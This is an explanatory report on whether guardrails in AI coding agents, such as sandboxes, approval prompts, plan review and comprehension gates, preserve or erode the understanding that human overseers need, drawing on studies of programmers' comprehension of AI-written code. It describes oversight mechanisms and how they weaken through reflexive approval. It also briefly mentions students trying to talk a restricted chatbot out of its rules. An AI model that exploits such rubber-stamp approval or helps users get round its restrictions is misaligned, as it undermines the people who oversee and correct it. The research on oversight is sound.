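# Can guardrails on AI coding tools train the humans who oversee them?

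## What counts as a guardrail, and what would it mean for one to train someone?

AI coding tools use large language models to write and change software in response to requests in ordinary language. Early versions completed a line of code or answered questions in a chat window. Coding agents also edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat these steps until the task is done. AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by the companies' own accounts, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), but people are still responsible for that code.

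A guardrail is a rule or step, enforced by the tool or the team, that limits what an AI coding tool may do or what a person may accept from it. Most guardrails exist to prevent damage, such as a deleted database or a bug that reaches customers. But a step that someone repeats dozens of times a day may also train that person, either to understand the code or only to click "approve" out of habit.

The difference matters for oversight capacity, meaning people's ability to notice, diagnose and correct an AI system's mistakes. Someone who checks a change today relies on understanding they built earlier, often by writing code themselves. If a guardrail keeps today's code sound but adds nothing to that understanding, the same person may be worse at checking next year, when there will probably be more code to check. A person can rightly stop an agent from deleting a folder without understanding a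 line of the program, so Bodkin and colleagues' description of approval without comprehension as "meaningless" is too strong as a general claim. It does fit approvals meant to confirm that the code itself is sound.

### From request to merge

Suppose a university wants students to be able to enrol in a course with one click, and a developer asks a coding agent to make the change. The agent reads the existing files, makes an edit, runs the tests, reads any error messages and edits again. *How Claude Code works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, describes this cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The developer can interrupt at any point, or can have the agent write a plan and wait for approval before editing. When the agent stops, the developer looks over the result and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the team's shared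 code. A colleague reviews the proposal, and someone merges it.

The function in this change sends the student's choice to the database, waits for the answer, and shows the course in the student's list if the save worked. If the save failed, it puts the screen back as it was. In JavaScript, the keyword `await` makes the function wait. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) used such a function in an experiment with novice programmers, and deliberately broke it by removing `await` and the lines that undo a failed save. Everything looks fine on a fast connection, but the course now appears in the list whether or not the database has stored it, and it can vanish when the student reloads the page.

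A person could catch this at any stage, but people seem to pay most attention before the agent starts and after it finishes. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use agents at work, most of them at one large technology company. These developers set limits before a task began, worked out plans with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched the agent while it ran. The interviews date from the summer of 2025, and the volume of code to review has grown since. In *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, GitHub warns that the usual sequence of review and merge breaks down once one developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning.

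### Four kinds of guardrail

Guardrails differ in how much a person has to do when the step comes round, and for training that is the difference that counts.

Some guardrails leave the person with nothing to do. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. File permissions similarly limit access to files, and automatic tests run the program and check whether it behaves as specified. While the agent writes the enrolment function, a sandbox can keep it away from the real student records, and a test can click the button, reload the page and look for the course. The developer doesn't have to think about either. Whoever writes the test does have to imagine a slow or failed save, because on a fast connection the test may well pass without `await`. But agents now tend to write tests with very little encouragement, as the programmer Simon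 Willison observes, so that thinking can also happen without a person.

At an approval prompt, the agent stops and requests permission to edit the enrolment file or run a command, and the developer answers yes or no. The developer has to judge whether the action is safe and belongs to the task, but does not need to know what `await` does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The gap does not prove that people think harder about plans, since most commands are harmless and a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, Anthropic took the approval rate as a sign of reflexive clicking and has largely replaced the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new terminal sessions now start by default in a mode where a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews most actions.

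Plan approval and code review require judgment. A plan for the enrolment button might include the line "show the course at once, then save it in the background". This is a reasonable design because it makes the page feel quick, but it is safe only if the program can undo the display when the save fails. A developer has to notice this to judge the plan properly, and a reviewer who later reads the changed lines has to check what the student sees if the database never responds. Teams sometimes make these steps compulsory. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon that required two-person review of changes to around 335 critical systems.

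A reviewer can press "approve" without having judged anything. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. For them, the review still formally took place but was reduced to a yes or no.

A comprehension gate tries to close that loophole by blocking a change until the person has shown that they understand it. For the enrolment function, the person might have to explain how the code deals with a failed save. Under the marking scheme that Sankaranarayanan used, an answer passes if it explains that the program waits for the database to confirm, so that the screen cannot differ from the stored record. An answer that only says the function sends the course to the database and then updates the screen does not pass. Other gates are easier to pass. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes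 a tool that generates multiple-choice questions from the changed lines and blocks the merge until someone answers them. Passing a gate may prove very little if the person can paste the question into a chatbot, which is one reason Bodkin and colleagues want their proposed audits of AI researchers to be oral exams without AI.

Some cases are hard to classify. In Claude Code's optional Learning style, the agent marks a spot in the file, then stops and waits for the person to write that piece of code, according to Anthropic's *Output styles*. The person has to do more than make a judgment, but doesn't have to explain anything. A student in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it. No tool or team enforced that habit, so it is not a guardrail, though it may well have the same effect.

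### Four outcomes and three comparisons

"Training" could refer to several results, and a guardrail can deliver one without the others.

The simplest effect a guardrail can have is to improve the current output, so that the enrolment button works and students stay enrolled. Understanding the code is a separate effect, and means the developer can reason about this function, repair it and extend it. Skill carries over to other programs, so a developer who meets an unfamiliar payment form will think to ask what happens when the payment fails. Retention is how much of that understanding or skill remains after days or weeks.

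Research on coding tools has often measured only output. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) separates output from understanding, and understanding from learning general skills. In the paper's experiment with 54 students, how well a student's program worked was almost unrelated to how well the student understood it, after controlling for background knowledge and the type of AI tool. Showing that a guardrail improves code therefore doesn't show that it improves anyone's understanding of that code.

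The claim that a guardrail builds understanding or skill is much stronger than the claim that people lose less of either with it than with unrestricted AI, and each claim needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| The guardrail builds skill | The same people before and after, with a larger gain than in a group that took the same tests but did not work under the guardrail |
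| The guardrail preserves skill or understanding | People who did the same work by hand; for skill, also the person's own earlier level |
| People lose less than they would with unrestricted AI | People who used the same AI without the guardrail |

Nobody has an earlier understanding of new code to preserve, so the sensible comparison is with how well people understand code they wrote themselves.

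Sankaranarayanan's experiment shows why the choice of comparison group matters. One group worked by hand, another had unrestricted AI, and a third had the same AI behind a comprehension gate. Afterwards, the gated group repaired the broken enrolment function far more often than the unrestricted group and slightly less often than the manual group. Without the manual group, a reader could easily have concluded that the gate builds competence. The full comparison supports a weaker claim, that people lose less competence with the gate than with unrestricted AI. It is also compatible with the gate preserving competence, although groups of 26 are too small to rule out a real shortfall against the manual group. It cannot show that the gate builds competence, because participants took the repair test only once.

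Balepur and colleagues compared an agent with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. They had no group without AI, partly because people told not to use AI in such studies often use it anyway. Their findings concern the difference between handing over the writing and doing it with hints, a narrower question than how AI affects understanding.

### Cognitive debt

Cognitive debt is the gap between what people understand of a software system and what they need to understand to work on it. This is close to the working definition in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 practitioner sources. The name plays on "technical debt", the older term for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) locates technical debt in the code and cognitive debt in people,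 or more exactly in teams. Its example is a group of students who built their product quickly but stalled in week eight, when simple changes broke things in unexpected places and nobody could say why the group had made certain design decisions.

In Storey's view, no one person has to understand everything, as long as the team does collectively. A comprehension gate checks one person at a time, so a team could pass every gate and still have nobody who knows how the pieces fit together. As defined, the gap narrows if people understand more or if they need to understand less, for example because agents reliably repair their own mistakes. A guardrail can change how much people understand, but how much overseers will need to understand is a separate dispute.

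### How researchers measure understanding

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so every study measures a stand-in for it. The most important one for oversight is performance on an unassisted test taken after the AI is withdrawn.

Quizzes are the most common way to measure understanding. Balepur and colleagues had a language model write questions about each student's own program, such as what a given snippet is for or how the page would behave if someone changed it. A good quiz can distinguish people who followed the program's logic from people who only watched the code appear, but it cannot show that they would know what to do when the program fails. People can also guess on multiple-choice questions, so the researchers gave a sample of the questions to two students who had not seen the code, and they scored below chance.

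The same study tested recall by asking students to pick out which functions existed in their own program and which of two equivalent snippets was theirs. Recall shows whether someone paid attention, but it is rather weak evidence of understanding. An expert can forget a function's name and still know how the program works, and a novice can remember `await` without knowing why it is there.

Finding planted faults is closer to what an overseer does. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) altered programs so that they still compiled but misbehaved, for instance by reversing a condition or shifting a number by one. Their 35 participants then looked for the faults in code they had written themselves, code they had produced with an AI chatbot, and code they had never seen. The task is the same for all three kinds of code and is easy to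 mark. The unseen code also provides a baseline for how well people do with general ability and no history with the program. But participants found more than half of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, so the score mixes memory with reasoning. They also knew that there were faults to find, which someone reviewing an agent's work normally does not.

In repair and extension tests, the participant has to fix the vanishing courses or add a feature without an agent to write the code. This tests diagnosis and correction as well as noticing, and it is hard to fake. But success doesn't depend only on understanding the code, since a strong programmer can repair code they have never seen, and tidy code is easier to extend. Balepur and colleagues found that students who had used the agent began the extension task with better programs, which partly made up for their weaker comprehension.

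Self-ratings are easy to collect but only partly reliable. In the study by Oertel and colleagues, higher ratings were associated with faster fault-finding, but about half the participants rated their understanding of the AI-assisted code and their own code the same.

Both Oertel and Balepur kept the comprehension test secret during the first task, since people who expect a test may study the code more closely than usual. With a comprehension gate, everybody knows the question is coming. They may pass by making an extra effort that stops when the team removes the gate, so the pass rate is poor evidence of training.

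All three experiments tested people on the programs they had just been working with, in the same session. A novice who restores the missing `await` within a couple of hours of explaining it has shown that they understand one function. A test of skill and retention would need to use an unfamiliar program with the same kind of flaw, some weeks later and without AI help.

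## What do programmers understand of code that AI wrote for them?

In most experiments so far, programmers have understood code that AI wrote for them less well than code they wrote themselves. The gap ranged from very large on some questions to not measurable on others. A guardrail meant to build or preserve understanding has to improve on this baseline, so it matters what people could do with the AI in each experiment and what the researchers counted as understanding.

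### Learning a new library with a chatbot

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two small tasks in Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. Asynchronous code, such as the enrolment function, starts a slow job and does other work until the result arrives. The tasks were to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and to fetch records and handle missing ones. Nearly all the participants had been coding for at least four years, but none had used Trio. Half of them had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. The other half had the instructions and web search, which the AI group could also use. After at most 35 minutes of programming, everyone took a quiz on Trio without using AI. The questions were about the library rather than each person's own program,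 so the quiz is closer to a test of skill than of understanding.

People with AI scored about 50%, and people without it scored about 67%. The paper calls this a 17% reduction, but the gap is 17 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the score of those without AI. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the exact figure is a little uncertain. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than roughly three-quarters of the people who worked without AI.

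AI users were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, one of the skills that matter most for oversight. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some errors were typos that nobody learned anything from, but others involved the library's central concepts. For instance, Python prints a warning when a programmer forgets to `await` a function, and to fix it the programmer has to work out what `await` does, which the quiz later tested. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, an agent that fixes its own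 errors before anyone sees them also takes away useful practice. But the researchers had not planned the breakdown by question type, and they did not vary the number of errors directly.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| What the participants did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
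| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions and ended by handing over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check or repair their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The participants in this table chose how to work, so their scores can't show whether a tool that made everyone ask questions would help them learn. People who delegated everything scored 39%, and people who delegated everything and then asked questions scored 86%. But those who asked questions may have been more curious than average, or may have already known enough to ask good ones, and perhaps would have scored well under any rule. Similarly, the people who kept sending their code back for repair may have been struggling anyway. The groups are also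 tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people. To find out whether asking questions causes learning, researchers would have to assign people at random to different ways of using the AI.

AI users who typed out the generated code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same on the quiz. This is weak evidence against guardrails that only slow people down.

### Building a program with an agent

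Most of Shen and Tamkin's AI users did at least some of the thinking themselves, and about a third never asked the assistant to write any code. An agent does the thinking and writes the code by default. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students built a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, where each player places two symbols per turn. Half of them used an agent that edited their files directly, and the others used the chatbot limited to short, generic snippets. Both ran on GPT-4.1, but the chatbot could not see the students' code and refused to do the project for them.

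Agent users finished faster, and their games followed more of the rules. They then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

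Guessing would score 50% on the question about the two snippets, so agent users could barely recognise their own program. This result is striking but perhaps not very alarming, because the question tests recall. The question about purpose matters more because a reviewer has to answer it for almost every change.

But the two groups did equally well on the last type of question. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. The first explanation isn't very convincing, since both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong. If the second is right, agent users had lost track of what was in their program but could still reason about a piece of it when shown it. That would be a narrower loss than the other three rows suggest, and less worrying for oversight. However, each student answered only three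 questions of this type, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

Agent users also had more code to understand. Their JavaScript files, which held most of the game's logic, averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users. Among agent users, those with longer files tended to have lower comprehension. Part of the comprehension gap may therefore come from the amount of code rather than from who wrote it. The two are hard to separate in practice, because people use agents largely to produce more code.

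The students then had 20 minutes to extend their games with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot, so the test was not quite unassisted. The two groups did about equally well. In the researchers' statistical model, the agent's better starting code raised extension scores by about 18 percentage points, while weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20, so the effects roughly cancelled out. The second estimate calls for some caution because the researchers randomly assigned the tool but not comprehension, and students who understand their own code well may be better at extending code in general. Still, the result suggests that a team could overlook weaker comprehension if it judged the agent only by how well the next feature turned out.

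### Why diffs and summaries were not enough

Agent users understood less of their code, even though the agent gave them the ordinary means of reviewing it. The agent showed each edit as a diff, which sets the new lines against the old ones, and let the student accept or reject it. It also summarised what it had done.

Students who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who typed their next request, which accepted the previous changes automatically. But the students who went file by file also knew more about web programming to begin with, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. Reviewing code therefore seems to be a poor substitute for writing it, at least when review is optional. The experiment didn't test what would happen if a tool made people review each file.

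Asking for explanations did not clearly help either. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, the lowest score for any style of prompting, whereas the participants who asked for explanations in Shen and Tamkin's study were among the best performers. These groups are small and self-selected, so the disagreement probably means very little, and neither result is a good basis for designing a guardrail.

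The restricted chatbot is more informative because it was itself a guardrail. Balepur and colleagues set out to study the agent, but their randomised experiment also tested the chatbot's restrictions. People who used the chatbot understood more of their code than people who used an unrestricted agent. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the restrictions preserved understanding. The chatbot also could not see or edit the code and gave only short answers, and any one of these restrictions may account for most of the difference.

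The limit had obvious drawbacks. Chatbot users produced less accurate programs, one called the tool "totally useless", and five tried to talk it out of its rules. For future tasks, chatbot users rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 and their own tool 2.7. People probably won't accept a restriction like this voluntarily. A polite instruction may not be enough either. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings.

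### Two days later

All of these tests took place within minutes of the programming. The gap could in principle close over the next few days, for instance if people who wrote code by hand soon forgot it. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, unusually tested people twice. Novice students had 30 minutes to solve three C programming problems with either ChatGPT-4.5 or a Google search with its AI features turned off. They answered the same ten open questions about the tasks and the programming concepts behind them right afterward and again 48 hours later.

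The 29 students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the programming problems, and the 26 without it scored 69%. But on the questions, ChatGPT users scored 41% straight after the session and 39% two days later, while the others scored 53% and 52%. The groups seem to have forgotten at the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had learned less during the session rather than forgotten more afterwards.

Two days after the session, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not produce even part of a line of code from their own solution when asked, compared with one student in the other group.

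Two days is a short time, and the second test slightly overstates how much everyone remembered, because answering a question is practice for answering it again. That may be why the scores hardly fell. The questions also tested recall, not the ability to write or repair a program. Not every experiment shows such a loss. Bergh and Vassar themselves describe an early study of novices learning Python, in which AI help improved the students' code and had no significant effect on what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

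The students without AI may have remembered more because they wrote the code or simply because they spent longer on it. They worked for 24 minutes on average, against 16 for ChatGPT users, and took almost twice as long on the hardest problem. Bergh and Vassar say their study cannot distinguish between these explanations. In the Trio experiment, the gap appeared even though the two groups took about the same time. Time alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the AI users in that experiment spent less of their time coding.

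If time does matter, friction might help after all, as long as people spend the extra minutes on the problem and not on retyping.

### Finding planted faults

Of these studies, the fault-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues most closely resembles what an overseer does. Participants found 88.5% of the planted faults in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a chatbot, and 67% in code they had never seen. Each participant searched all three kinds of code, so differences between people cannot explain the result. After adjusting for experience and other factors, the researchers estimated that a participant needed 33 seconds to find a fault in their own code, 42 seconds in AI-assisted code and 87 seconds in unseen code.

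By this measure, AI-assisted code is much closer to self-written code than to a stranger's. People who write prompts, read the answers and fit them into a program learn a fair amount about it. This is more encouraging than the quiz results, but it applies only to the person who did the prompting. A colleague who reviews the pull request has never seen the code, which is roughly the situation in which participants missed a third of the faults. Participants also raised more false alarms in unseen code, where 13% of the places they marked were fine, compared with 2% to 3% in self-written and AI-assisted code.

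The experiment also gives a rough idea of how the loss of understanding affects programmers' work. On these small tasks, participants finished their program about ten minutes sooner with the chatbot, then spent half a minute longer searching it for faults than they spent searching their own code. They missed about one in five faults in the AI-assisted code, compared with one in nine in the code they wrote themselves. Whether the time saved justifies the additional missed faults depends on what the code is for.

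The difference remained even though the AI-assisted and self-written programs had met the same standard. Participants could not move on until their program passed a set of tests prepared by the researchers. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

Participants who relied more on the chatbot, copying more of the task description into their prompts and keeping more of its lines in the final program, took longer to find each fault. As with the Trio patterns, they had chosen to work this way. Five participants also said that mistakes they had made while programming later helped them know where to look for faults, which fits Shen and Tamkin's idea that people learn from their own errors.

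### Working in existing code

Developers spend much of their time changing existing programs, and the evidence for a gap is weaker for this kind of work. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to a sports analytics website of about 3,800 lines. The students worked on one feature without AI, then on a similar one with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant built into the code editor, for up to 30 minutes each. After each round, they took a quiz on how the website worked.

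With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the work in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on comprehension with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

This result should not be very reassuring. With only 15 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of understanding. The students also always used Copilot second, when they already knew their way around the website. That familiarity should have raised their scores and may have hidden a loss, although tiredness towards the end of a session of nearly two hours could have lowered their scores. It is safer to conclude that the students' output was much better with Copilot, but their understanding did not visibly improve.

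After half an hour of working without Copilot, the students could answer only about half of the questions. People who work without AI may not understand much of a large, unfamiliar codebase either, at least at first, so a guardrail that merely matched their performance would not set a high standard.

Qiao and colleagues also looked at how the students worked with Copilot. Students in the top half for comprehension looked back at the code about 11 times right after writing some of it, compared with twice for the rest. Those in the bottom half spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's suggestions and replies, compared with 8% for the top half. A guardrail might try to encourage programmers to look back at new code more often. But the researchers divided the students by their scores afterwards, and strong programmers may just check more. It is therefore unclear whether weaker programmers would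 benefit from being pushed to do so.

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, with 21 participants, that found little difference in comprehension between those with and without AI, according to a summary by Oertel and colleagues. But a similar average can hide people who are learning very little. Participants whom the researchers classed as steered by the AI did well only while they had it, and struggled when they had to explain code or apply what they had learned elsewhere.

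AI can also explain code instead of writing it. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 novices read short Java programs with and without a chatbot and then answer questions on their own. The chatbot did not measurably improve their comprehension, but most scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. While they had the chatbot, the novices also reacted about 11% more slowly to a small vibrating device, a sign of greater mental effort, but they did not report that the work felt harder. The study is only indirect evidence about AI-written code, but it suggests that people are poor judges of how much effort it takes to use an AI tool, so a guardrail may add effort even when it feels effortless.

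### Why the gap varies so much

Where these teams found a clear difference in understanding, AI users did worse. The results otherwise vary, for reasons that bear directly on guardrails.

Some of the variation comes from how much of the work the AI did. In the experiment by Bergh and Vassar, about half of the ChatGPT users pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while the other half wrote their own code and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. An average across both groups probably understates the effect on people who delegate everything and overstates it for those who only ask occasional questions. An agent leaves less room for light use, which may be one reason some of the gaps Balepur and colleagues measured are so large.

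The choice of test matters at least as much. The largest gap in these studies, 96% against 59%, is for recognising one's own code, and the smallest is for predicting the effect of a change. Memory matters in fault-finding too. Oertel and colleagues' participants attributed 59% of the faults they found in self-written code to memory, but only 34% of those they found in AI-assisted code.

This could overstate the long-term benefit of writing code by hand. Someone who wrote a function twenty minutes ago remembers it well enough to notice when a line has changed. A year later, the same person has probably forgotten most of the details and has to read it almost as if someone else had written it. Whether writing by hand still helps then depends on what else the programmer gained from it, such as a sense of how the whole system fits together or a general skill at debugging. A guardrail that only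 improves memory of recently written code would be of little use to someone overseeing that code a year later.

Chance also affects the size of the gap. In Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, quiz scores differed by 1.7 standard deviations. In the main study, with 52 people and slightly different materials, they differed by 0.74. Small experiments often exaggerate effects in this way, and such a large change between two versions of the same study is a reason to be wary of any precise figure. The evidence allows little more precision than saying that programmers understand code somewhat worse, and sometimes much worse, when AI wrote it for them.

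### How far the results carry

Most of the participants were students. The main exceptions were the professional and freelance programmers in the Trio experiment and the mixed group that searched for faults. Experienced people don't seem to be immune. In the Trio experiment, people without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better, whether they used the agent or the chatbot. But with the agent, their programs were no more accurate than those of students who knew less. A team that judges people by what they deliver with an agent may therefore be unable to tell who understands the work.

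The tasks were also short, and participants had little reason to learn from them. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to work as fast as they could. Balepur and colleagues offered course credit and did not mention that questions would follow. Developers who expect to be woken at night when their code fails have a better reason to study it, but they may also have less time. The experiments don't show which matters more.

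All the named models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. Oertel and colleagues' chatbot failed on its first attempt at one of their tasks, a simple grade calculator, in all ten trials. Participants had to sort out the problems, which probably taught them something about the code. A current agent would usually hand them a finished program. For similar reasons, Shen and Tamkin regard their result with a chatbot as a lower bound on how much thinking people will hand over to an agent.

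They are probably right, but better models could also make code easier to understand by writing shorter and clearer programs. Balepur and colleagues' students understood shorter programs better, and Oertel and colleagues note that a stronger model's output might match what developers expect and so be easier to follow. None of these experiments followed professional developers using current agents on their own codebases for months, which is how most guardrails would be used.

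## When do constraints help people learn, and when do they get in the way?

Constraints seem to help people learn when they leave more of the thinking to the learner. They get in the way when they take over the thinking or prevent a mistake the learner would have learned from. Most of the evidence comes from schools and psychology laboratories, and much of it is decades older than AI coding tools. It is only indirect evidence about professional developers, but it gives a team reasons to expect some guardrails to teach more than others.

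### Producing an answer instead of reading one

People remember a word better if they produce it than if they read it. Psychologists call this the generation effect. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave students a rule, such as "synonym", a word, such as "rapid", and the first letter of the word they had to produce, such as "f". Nearly everyone answered "fast". Students also read complete pairs aloud. In the last of the five experiments, which used rhymes, students recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read.

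The benefit may be narrow. In a recognition test, students did better on the words they had produced, but no better on the cue words that had prompted them. The results for recall were less clear. If code works the same way, a developer who writes one function by hand will remember that function, but won't necessarily know the agent's code around it any better.

Those percentages may also overstate the effect. Each student in that experiment produced some words and read others, and Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found evidence that this design exaggerates the difference, for instance because people pay different amounts of attention to the two kinds of word. Participants in the fault-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues also worked both with and without AI, so the gap between self-written and AI-assisted code may be exaggerated too.

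Explaining something is another way of producing an answer, and it seems to improve understanding as well as memory. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each of the 101 sentences in a text on blood circulation, while ten others read the text twice. The students who explained improved by 32 percentage points from pretest to posttest, and the others improved by 22. On the harder questions, which required students to infer things the text did not state, the gains were 23 and 13 points. But the students who explained spent about two hours on the text and the others about one, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

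Chi and colleagues counted a student's remark as an explanation only if it added something to the sentence, such as that the wall between the two halves of the heart stops the blood from mixing. Restating the sentence in other words did not count. The four students who explained most all ended up with a correct picture of the circulation, though they may have been unusually able or interested. Sankaranarayanan's marking scheme for the enrolment function relies on much the same distinction between restating and explaining.

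A later meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues supports the effect. Across 69 comparisons, prompting people to explain improved their results by about half a standard deviation, which would put the average prompted learner ahead of roughly 70% of unprompted learners. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists the results by type of prompt. Open questions had an effect of 0.56 standard deviations across 36 comparisons. Multiple-choice prompts had an effect of only 0.24, but this comes from two comparisons and could be due to chance. Fill-in-the-blank prompts did better than open questions, also in two comparisons, so it is too early to rule out the simpler formats.

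In mathematics, prompting learners to explain improves their scores on immediate tests, but there is much less evidence that it improves retention or works reliably in ordinary classrooms.

### Friction and the expectation of a test

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make learning harder at the time but improve what people retain. Spreading practice over several days is a common example. Manu Kapur's idea of productive failure is similar. Students attempt a problem before they learn the method for solving it. The method then makes more sense to them because they have seen where their own attempts failed. Cognitive forcing, which can mean making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, has a similar rationale.

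Extra difficulty helps only when the effort goes into what people are supposed to learn, which is probably why retyping the AI's code did not help the programmers in the Trio experiment.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, showed how a short delay can redirect effort in this way. Cognitive offloading means using a tool or a physical action to reduce mental work. In their first experiment, 172 students copied patterns of 12 pictures on a tablet, but could not see the original and their copy at the same time. They could either memorise several pictures at once or keep looking back. Half of them had to wait two seconds each time they looked back. These students looked back less often and copied less well, but they remembered the patterns better in a surprise test.

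The delay worked because it made relying on the tablet slower than remembering. A delay before an agent answers might similarly encourage a developer to try the problem first, but a delay before a merge probably won't, because by then the developer can only wait.

In another experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues made half the students copy one picture at a time, which is about as much offloading as the task allows. They also warned half of each group that a memory test would follow. The table shows how many of the 12 pictures in a pattern the students later put in the right place.

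| How the students copied | No warning of a test | Warning of a test |
|---|---|---|
| As they liked | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| One picture at a time | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Students who offloaded heavily without a warning remembered less than half of what they would have otherwise. A warning nearly eliminated this loss, though the warned students still recognised fewer pictures than those who had copied as they liked. The warned students also spent about ten seconds longer on each pattern than the unwarned students, which may explain part of the improvement.

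This is encouraging for comprehension gates because it suggests that people can hand over most of a task and still learn from it if they expect to need the knowledge. The warning made little difference to students who were already using their memory. If the same is true of programming, a gate will most help developers who would otherwise delegate everything. But remembering where a picture goes is much easier than understanding a program, and the students took the test in the same session. Slamecka and Graf also found that telling students about a test made no difference to their memory for words.

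### Training wheels for a word processor

The closest early parallel to a guardrail on a coding tool is a restricted word processor from the 1980s. In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, Carroll and Carrithers took a commercial program and disabled functions that beginners rarely need but that often get them into trouble. Beginners learned more efficiently with this version in two experiments, by trying things out in one and following a manual in the other.

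This result counts against always leaving people to learn from their own mistakes. A beginner who opens an obscure menu and can't get out may spend a long time learning almost nothing about writing a letter. Some errors in the Trio experiment, such as typos, were equally useless. Blocking such errors leaves learners more time for more useful ones.

Whether a constraint helps people learn also depends on whether the software blocks errors or only their consequences. Catrambone and Carroll (1987), in *Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration*, describe the purpose of training wheels as protecting new users from the consequences of common errors. A beginner can still choose the wrong function, notice the mistake and try something else without first having to rescue the document.

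Carroll also tried nearly the opposite approach with the Minimal Manual, a short guide that specifically trained people to recognise errors and recover from them (Carroll, 1987). In two experiments, people learned more efficiently with it than with a comparable commercial manual. The two manuals also differed in other ways, including length, so the result can't be attributed to the error training alone. Software can easily combine the two approaches by blocking errors that people learn nothing from and letting them practise recovering from the rest.

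### When preventing an error removes the lesson

Two lines of research suggest that too much protection can hinder learning. The guidance hypothesis, from research on how people learn movements, holds that constant correction improves performance during practice but lowers it once the correction stops, because learners come to rely on the correction instead of noticing their own errors. In error management training, which is common in teaching people to use software, trainers let people make mistakes and encourage them to treat those mistakes as information about how the system works.

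A guardrail that prevents an error may therefore also keep the developer from learning from it. Something similar may have happened in the Trio experiment, where AI users ran into fewer errors and fell furthest behind on debugging. The forgotten `await` in the enrolment function is an error worth making, because a developer who sees a course vanish after reloading the page, and then finds out why, learns something that applies to other programs that save data in the background.

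The conflict between preventing harm and learning from errors is less severe than it first appears, because a sandbox can prevent an error's harmful consequences, such as lost enrolments, and still let people learn from it. They learn by noticing that something is wrong and working out why, so they need to see the failure and diagnose it themselves. Modern coding agents threaten this kind of learning more than sandboxes do, because the agents detect and diagnose errors for them.

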